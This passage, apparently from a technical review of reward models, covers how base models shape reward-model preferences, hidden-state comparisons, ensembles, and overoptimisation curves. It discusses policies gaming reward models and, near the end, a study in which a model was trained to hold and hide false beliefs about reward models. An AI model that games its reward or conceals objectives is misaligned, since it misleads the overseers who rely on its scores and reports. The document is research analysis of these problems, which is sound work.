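The split between Llama and Gemma exists before any reward training. Christian and colleagues calculated the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as ordinary language models, assign to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer. When asked for the best thing, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. These results held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions they were built from.

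They then expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. The idea comes from the mathematics of RLHF, in which a policy is supposed to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the ideal result of that compromise is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right),$$

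where $\pi$ is the probability each model gives to the response, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how costly it is to move away from the old model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those responses. The formula works for almost any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

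The plain log-ratio has a practical flaw, which the made-up probabilities in this table illustrate (with $\beta = 1$):

| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Piece of code | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 6.91 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The piece of code has by far the highest log-ratio, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities (last column). To check this measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". All ten trained words ranked at the top by weighted log-ratio between the original and the altered Gemma.

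Of the roughly 85,500 tokens that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B share, "Freedom" had the highest weighted log-ratio between the two models. "Love" had the second lowest, above only "**", the Markdown symbol for bold text. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

The weighted version measures which words account for most of the visible difference between two models. The weighting breaks the formula, so the result is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other. It also doesn't independently confirm the split, because it uses the same kind of log-probabilities as the test on 82 nouns. It does add that "Freedom" came out at the top and "Love" near the bottom without anyone choosing either word in advance.

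The rest of the list is harder to interpret. The tokens Llama favours most relative to Gemma include "Friend", "Har" and "Un", which may be the beginnings of the communion words "Friendship", "Harmony" and "Unity". If Gemma's larger vocabulary stores "Harmony" as one token and Llama's splits it in two, Llama will appear to favour "Har" even if both models give "Harmony" the same probability.

### Different base models, same preference data

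The ten reward models differ in size and training as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own in pairs. Each pair had one model built on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and one on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, both trained with the same data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss. They trained one pair on about 77,000 Skywork preferences and other pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a different collection.

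With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. The models moved towards each other, as Gemma's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while Llama's rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". The source of the data made little difference, but reducing the gap seemed to require about 100,000 preferences or more.

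That threshold is a rough estimate because it depends on a handful of training runs and one question about the greatest thing ever. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. This may preserve more of the base model than training every weight would, so full training might close the gap with the same amount of data.

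In two cases, 100,000 preferences weren't enough. In one, GRM reward models built on Llama and Gemma still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences. But as Christian and colleagues point out, the GRM method deliberately keeps the hidden states useful for generating text, which probably preserves what the base model already encoded.

The other case is a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its distance from the Llama model didn't shrink during training on the Skywork data and persisted with 106,000 preferences from the other collection. It's less clear that this distance reflects values. After training on the Skywork data, the model's highest-scoring answer to the question about the greatest thing ever was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of the legal text in software licences, followed by "Create" and "Learning". The model hasn't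 learned to answer the question well, so the relative order of love and freedom, which rank much further down, may mean little.

Researchers don't know how the preference gets from the language model into the score. Reward training discards the matrix that turned hidden states into word probabilities, so the score can't simply copy those probabilities. But the final hidden state may still encode how predictable the last word was. If labellers tend to choose answers that a language model rates as probable, training will raise the scores of predictable words, and each reward model will give higher scores to the words that were probable under its own base model. This would also explain why reward models often give common words higher scores. Researchers could test it by training two copies of one base model on ordinary text for a few extra hours, with "love" as a frequent answer in one copy's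 text and "freedom" in the other's, and then training both as reward models on the same preferences.

Training on preference data is also unlikely to remove the difference, since labellers probably seldom compare anything like love and freedom. Where the data don't determine a ranking, the reward model keeps the base model's tendencies.

### The same pattern in trained policies

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found something similar in policies. They gave language models short scenes. In one, a baker's friend tastes a bad cake and must choose one of eight comments, such as "not amazing". They used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model puts on being informative, on being kind and on how it comes across to the listener.

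One study trained policies in eight configurations that combined two base models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The base model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the training method.

The comparison between base model and dataset is partly unfair. In the four configurations that used reinforcement learning, ArmoRM supplied the reward for every dataset, so the dataset's preferences could affect the policy only indirectly, mainly through an earlier stage in which the policy imitated the chosen responses. The other four used DPO, which needs no reward model, so they are better evidence.

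### Comparing hidden states

Two networks' hidden states can't be compared number by number, because they may have different lengths and the same information may lie along different directions. The usual solution is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each network arranges a common set of texts. Researchers run $n$ texts through both networks and save the hidden states as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, after subtracting each column's average. Then

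$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two networks arrange the texts identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

CKA can be close to 1 for reward models that reward different things. Take four answers:

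| Answer | Topic | Honesty | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery, honest, long | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cookery, dishonest, short | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Medicine, honest, short | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Medicine, dishonest, long | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The first reward model has the hidden state (3 × topic, honesty) and the second has (3 × topic, length). Both have the reward direction $(0, 1)$, so one scores honesty and the other scores length. Because topic varies most, it dominates the calculation:

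$$\text{CKA} = \frac{36^2}{36^2 + 4^2} = \frac{1296}{1312} \approx 0.99.$$

But the models disagree about which medical answer is better. Real hidden states contain far more information about topic, language and grammar than about anything the score depends on, so a high CKA between two reward models would be weak evidence of shared values.

A high similarity score, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), may not show that networks learned anything similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while versions with random weights had 0.864. Networks with a similar architecture evidently process the same text in similar ways before they learn anything, and training makes them more different.

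The trained models' CKA also depends heavily on the layer, reaching 0.944 in the middle layers. When Usama and Chang divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct, they found a CKA of 0.875 before that point and only 0.274 after it. If reward models behave similarly, two of them might represent a response in much the same way and then evaluate it differently. But these were ordinary language models, which have many possible outputs. Reward models are all trained to produce a single score that fits similar labels, which could make their last layers more alike.

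As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the hidden states or sparse-autoencoder features of independently trained reward models. The closest result comes from Nadaf, who compared how the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer builds up layer by layer along the reward direction in Skywork and ArmoRM. The two models' curves had correlations of 0.846 for a helpfulness pair, 0.807 for a safety pair and 0.844 for a correctness pair.

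These correlations are weaker evidence than they sound, because any two curves that start near zero and rise towards the end will be strongly correlated. If one model's gap grew in proportion to depth and another's in proportion to the fifth power of depth, the first would reach half its final size at a depth of 0.50 and the second at 0.87, yet their curves would still correlate at 0.82. The comparison was also limited to one pair of answers per quality, as Nadaf acknowledges, and to two Llama models with the same number of layers.

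Christian and colleagues have released checkpoints from their controlled training runs, which make a better experiment possible. Researchers could fit a linear map from the Llama reward model's hidden states to the Gemma model's on ordinary text, then score the mapped states with Gemma's reward direction. If these scores ranked new answers in the same order as Gemma's own scores, the two models would share the information that produces Gemma's score. Repeating the test with the original language models would show how much of that information was present before reward training. Unlike CKA, this test accounts for the reward direction.

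### Ensembles and their shared errors

Developers sometimes average the scores of several reward models, or take the lowest, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. How well this works depends on how far the mistakes are related. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ models has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{n}.$$

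With five models, this is 0.84 if $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.52 if $\rho = 0.4$. Adding more models never brings it below $\rho$.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied where the differences between independently trained reward models come from. The researchers pretrained several copies of the language model T5 with different random seeds, then fine-tuned several reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. The pretraining seed affects the whole network from the start, while the fine-tuning seed affects things like the order of the preference data. All the reward models for a task learned from the same preferences.

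The models were about equally accurate on answers like those in the training data, but their scores could differ widely on the less familiar answers that a policy produces during training. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both worked better than a single model. So the pretraining seed affects how a reward model scores unfamiliar answers, even when the architecture and preference data are the same. This fits the evidence that base models have a lasting effect on reward models, although the variation here is random and within one kind of model, rather than a systematic difference between Llama and Gemma.

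Some errors remained in every ensemble because all the members made them. On requests for help, for example, the models gave higher scores to answers formatted as lists. When the task was to write factually consistent summaries, they gave higher scores to short summaries with few specifics. A summary that leaves out the numbers can't get them wrong, so it does well on consistency but is less useful. Training on the consistency labels pushed every model toward scoring such summaries highly, whatever its seed.

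### Shared values, shared data or shared shortcuts

The figures for the crowd and the ten reward models allow a rough check on whether the models agree only because they have all learned what people value. For normally distributed scores, Kendall's $\tau$ converts to an ordinary correlation by $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$, so the average $\tau$ of 0.29 with the crowd becomes a correlation of 0.44, and the average of 0.55 between models becomes 0.76. If the models had nothing in common except what they learned of people's values, two models that each correlate with those values at 0.44 should correlate with each other at only $0.44^2 \approx 0.19$, rather than 0.76.

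Noise in the crowd's rankings lowers the models' correlation with them. But noise would have to account for about three quarters of the variance in the crowd's ratings to explain a correlation of 0.76. That seems too much for items with an average of 479 comparisons each. The models must share something that this crowd's rankings don't capture.

Some of it may be harmless. The models answered a different question from the crowd, so they may share an understanding of that question. They may also be closer to the values of another group of people.

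Other parts of the agreement are probably side effects of the data, such as the very low scores that several of the models give to names for groups of people. Reward models built on different base models also share shortcuts. Fein and colleagues tested reward models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa, and found that on average they penalised hedging heavily.

Controlled training can separate some of these causes. Training two reward models from the same base model on preference data from different labellers would show how much of their agreement comes from the base model. Using different base models and the same data would show how much comes from the data. Christian and colleagues have trained models in this second way, but they measured only agency and communion in detail.

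Neither comparison would distinguish a shared value from a shared shortcut, because reward models can learn both from labels. To tell them apart, researchers would need a crossed test like the one for attribute heads, with long and short versions of both honest and dishonest answers. If two reward models both preferred the honest answers at every length, their agreement would be evidence that they had learned to value honesty or something very close to it, but they would agree just as well if both preferred the long answers.

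## What happens when a language model is trained to maximise the score?

Training a policy on a reward model is another way to learn whether the score rewards honesty or length. Longer answers are often better in preference data, but a policy soon writes answers that don't follow this pattern. If padding raises the score more easily than accuracy does, the policy's answers will get longer without getting better.

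### Picking the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is $V + S$, where $V$ is the value people want and $S$ is a shortcut, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If $V$ and $S$ both have a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the winning score averages $1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.50$. On average, each part supplies a share of this equal to its share of the variance:

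$$\text{rise in } V = 1.77 \times \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_S^2}}, \qquad \text{rise in } S = 1.77 \times \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_S^2}}.$$

With equal spreads, value and shortcut each rise by 1.25. If the shortcut has twice the spread, value rises by 0.79 and the shortcut by 3.16. Selecting on value alone would have raised value by 1.77, so the shortcut reduces the gain in value. But value still rises, and would keep rising with more answers to choose from.

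For the answers to get worse, the shortcut has to cost something or have heavy tails (rare, extreme values). Suppose $S$ is the difference between an answer's length and the length people like best, and an answer loses $0.4 S^2$ in quality for being too long or too short. With equal spreads, best-of-n then gives these average changes:

| Answers to choose from | Rise in score | Change in quality |
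|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | +0.62 |
| 16 | 2.50 | +0.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | +0.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | +0.37 |

The score keeps rising, but quality peaks and then declines. This is overoptimisation.

Heavy tails can make value decline even if the shortcut doesn't make answers worse. Suppose the score equals the value exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 100 points. The highest-scoring of 100 answers rarely contains the phrase, and its value averages 2.27. The highest-scoring of 3,000 almost always contains it but is chosen from only a few answers that do, so its value averages 0.89. With 10,000 answers, the average recovers to about 1.5 because about ten answers contain the phrase. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes more generally that an imperfect score can produce curves of different shapes, including steady improvement, immediate decline,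 and decline followed by improvement.

### Overoptimisation curves since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured these curves for language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used labels from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

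They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$ over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

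where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then held up to $n = 60{,}000$. The length example gives nearly the same formula, since the gain in value grows in proportion to the winning margin, the cost grows with its square, and the margin is roughly proportional to $d$.

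Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores remained useful under more optimisation. Making the policy larger hardly changed the amount of overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues also derive the variance-share formula used above and note that it can't explain a decline. They attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, in which a feature such as length no longer indicates quality.

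Retraining the reward model on fresh preferences should help with this. Under simplifying assumptions, retraining $k$ times adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score in reinforcement learning, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is also a reward model. If it and the proxies both give longer answers higher scores, padding raises both scores and counts as an improvement. Since reward models often share shortcuts, the curves probably understate how much people would lose. Overoptimization also occurs in policies trained without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to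 policies trained directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variance when the labels had no errors and about 95% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well. $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows very slowly, increasing by a factor of only 1.4 as $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000.

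Their explanation uses the same normal draws as the best-of-16 example. The best of $m$ draws gains roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ responses, so the number of comparisons limits the gain however hard the policy is optimised. But the proof doesn't explain why the formula fits the experiment well, because it assumes that responses are unrelated to each other. A reward model that had learned to recognise accuracy could also recognise it in responses that nobody had compared. The proxies in the experiment must have done something like this, because the test prompts were new.

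Both studies of data size used a fixed pool of responses or a small synthetic setting. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed Qwen3 policies with up to 8 billion parameters through 600 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was the weighted share of a prompt's rubric criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on prompts from a different source than the training prompts.

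The stronger judge's score for the largest policy on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points. These results show that a policy can exploit a reward made of many named criteria, which is relevant to attribute heads even though a rubric judge isn't a reward model with a learned score.

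### Training the preference and attribute heads together

If overoptimisation happens because features stop indicating quality, a reward model with better features should withstand it for longer. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang and colleagues claim this advantage for their method of training preference and attribute heads together.

Their theorem, whose lower limit on the average attribute score can be too low to mean anything, rests mainly on an assumption about the hidden states. Let $\mu$ be the average difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses, and let $w_1, \dots, w_K$ be the fitted attribute heads. The assumption is that

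$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \cdot \mu \geq 0.$$

The attribute heads' total score must be, on average, at least as high for chosen responses as for rejected ones. The attributes don't have to correlate with each other, and one of them can score rejected responses higher if the others make up for it. This condition is reasonable for ordinary preference data. But the theorem only relates one learned score to other learned scores, and a policy could find responses that exploit all of them.

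The experiments are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models built on Gemma 2B with Skywork's preference pairs, then optimised a policy on prompts from another dataset, using PPO and best-of-n with up to 405 answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. With joint training, the gold score kept rising under both methods. With GRM, it rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n, while with ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length, it fell under PPO but rose under best-of-n. Averaging the scores of two separately trained networks, one for preference and one for attributes, worked worse than an ordinary reward model under best-of-n.

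The paper shows these results only as curves, but it gives numbers for accuracy. These come from models trained on 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, in per cent:

| Heads tested | Base model | Benchmark | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Attributes | Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Attributes | Gemma 2B | RM-Bench | 51.8 | 54.1 |
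| Attributes | Mistral 7B | RewardBench | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Attributes | Mistral 7B | RM-Bench | 52.0 | 64.4 |

Joint training clearly makes both kinds of head more accurate. That improvement may fully explain the protection against overoptimisation, because a more accurate score reflects more value relative to shortcuts. In the best-of-16 example, halving the shortcut's spread from 2 to 1 raises the gain in value from 0.79 to 1.25, whatever the network's structure. The jointly trained model's training data also included ratings that the ordinary model's did not.

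A useful control would be joint training with a single overall rating instead of separate attributes. If it worked as well, the separate attributes wouldn't be the reason joint training helps. The need for protection against overoptimisation also varies between base models. With Mistral 7B on unfamiliar prompts, neither the ordinary reward model nor GRM showed clear overoptimisation.

### The finite-evaluation argument

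Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no reward model can prevent the problem entirely. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer doesn't measure. An answer has $N$ qualities, the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, and the policy has limited effort to divide among all $N$. They assume that the policy acts as if it gave each quality a weight of

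$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1 - \lambda) w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is how much people care about the quality, $r_i$ is how much the evaluation rewards it (0 if it isn't covered), and $\lambda$ is how far the evaluation, rather than what people want, drives the policy.

Suppose people care equally about clarity and accuracy, the evaluation covers only clarity, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With one unit of effort, an even split is best and gives a total quality of 1.41. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = w = 1$ for clarity, the weights are 1 and 0.5. The policy then spends 80% of its effort on clarity, and total quality falls to 1.34. If $\lambda = 0.9$, it spends 99% on clarity, and the total falls to 1.09. Wang and Huang prove that there is always some loss when $\lambda$ is above 0 and the evaluation misses a quality. The proof alone doesn't show how serious the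 problem is, since the loss is 5% in the first case and 23% in the second.

One overall score could take every quality into account. Wang and Huang respond that a single number controls only one direction in the space of qualities, however complicated the network that computes it. But in their own model, what people want is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a reward model that computed this sum exactly would cause no distortion, even with only one output. The argument should therefore be about which qualities affect the score and by how much, rather than about the number of outputs. Every real score still very likely misses something, since labellers can't check everything.

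Wang and Huang accept that measuring more qualities narrows the gap. Effort spent on one quality can also improve related qualities that aren't measured, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. Wang and Huang maintain that neither effect closes the gap. The benefit of a reward model that scores attributes separately also depends on how developers use the scores, because they usually combine them into one number before the policy learns from them. A separate honesty score helps only if it makes that number respond to honesty in better proportion.

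Wang and Huang also propose predicting which qualities a policy will neglect by using automatic differentiation to calculate how strongly the score responds to each one. This would be very useful, but differentiation gives the score's sensitivity to token vectors and hidden states. Calculating its sensitivity to honesty, for example, requires first finding out how the network represents honesty. As an alternative, they suggest perturbation experiments, which amount to testing pairs of answers that differ in one quality, but their paper contains no experiments.

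### A policy taught false facts about reward models

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model without knowing anything about it, because training reinforces whatever scores highly. It could also deliberately use knowledge of what reward models favour. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied learned feedback patterns, built a model to investigate hidden objectives of this second kind. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. One belief was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Another was that they penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. Researchers then tried to discover what the model was hiding.

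*Diff Mining* looks for such objectives by comparing a model's token scores before and after fine-tuning. The tokens it found included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", which point to individual beliefs, and "AI", which points to their common theme. Training the model to hide the beliefs had evidently left traces. The method resembles that of Christian and colleagues, who expressed the difference between two language models as a reward, and it suggests a way to study a closed reward model through the policy trained on it.

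The experiment is weaker evidence about what policies learn in ordinary RLHF. The researchers invented the 52 preferences and taught them to the model, so it didn't learn them from its scores. The experiment does show that a policy can hold detailed beliefs about reward models while being trained not to reveal them. A policy with true beliefs about reward models might exploit quirks it would be unlikely to find by trial and error.

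### Has editing a reward model improved the policy?

Most of the evidence for editing a reward model's internals comes from benchmarks. *SteerRM*, for example, suppresses sparse-autoencoder features for style in six reward models and reports an average gain of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. Such gains may not carry over to policies trained on the edited models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes generative reward models that reason before judging. These did better on validation tests than versions that give only an answer, but the advantage often reversed when researchers used them to train policies.

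*BiasReducer* comes closest to showing that an edit helps the policy. For each named attribute, such as length, it calculates a vector $C$ from the covariance between the hidden states and a feature trained to track that attribute. It then changes only the reward direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the projection that Fein and colleagues used, but with $C$ in place of their direction. *BiasReducer* instead chooses the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on validation pairs by more than a set amount. For each new dataset, it then selects the attributes that most affect the scores there, without needing preference labels. Across five reward models, average accuracy on the hard RM-Bench comparisons rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

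The researchers then trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the original and the edited version of a reward model built on Mistral 7B. They used GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces answers scoring above the average for their prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies trained with the edited version to be less needlessly verbose and less sycophantic, with comparable quality. This doesn't show that the answers became more accurate or useful, and the result comes from a single reward model with unusually large biases. On a test in which style conflicts with people's choices, the edit raised that model's accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1%, the largest gain among the five reward models.

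A policy may also exploit biases that the edit leaves in the score. Suppose the score is the sum of value to readers, length and bold text, all independent and with equal spread. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises each by 1.02 standard deviations on average. With length removed from the score, value and bold text each rise by 1.25. If length was harmless and the extra bold text harms readers more than the extra value helps them, the edit has made the answers worse.

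Lamparth found something similar in the experiment where a length penalty made a policy overconfident. Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither the policy's confidence nor its accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions but not on multiple-choice ones, so a test with only multiple-choice questions would have missed the harm. Lamparth also reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning and concluded that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

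As of October 2026, nobody appears to have shown that editing a reward model's internals leads a policy to give answers that people judge better overall. Huo and colleagues got a better policy without editing the internals, by discarding responses whose hidden states were far from those of familiar examples.
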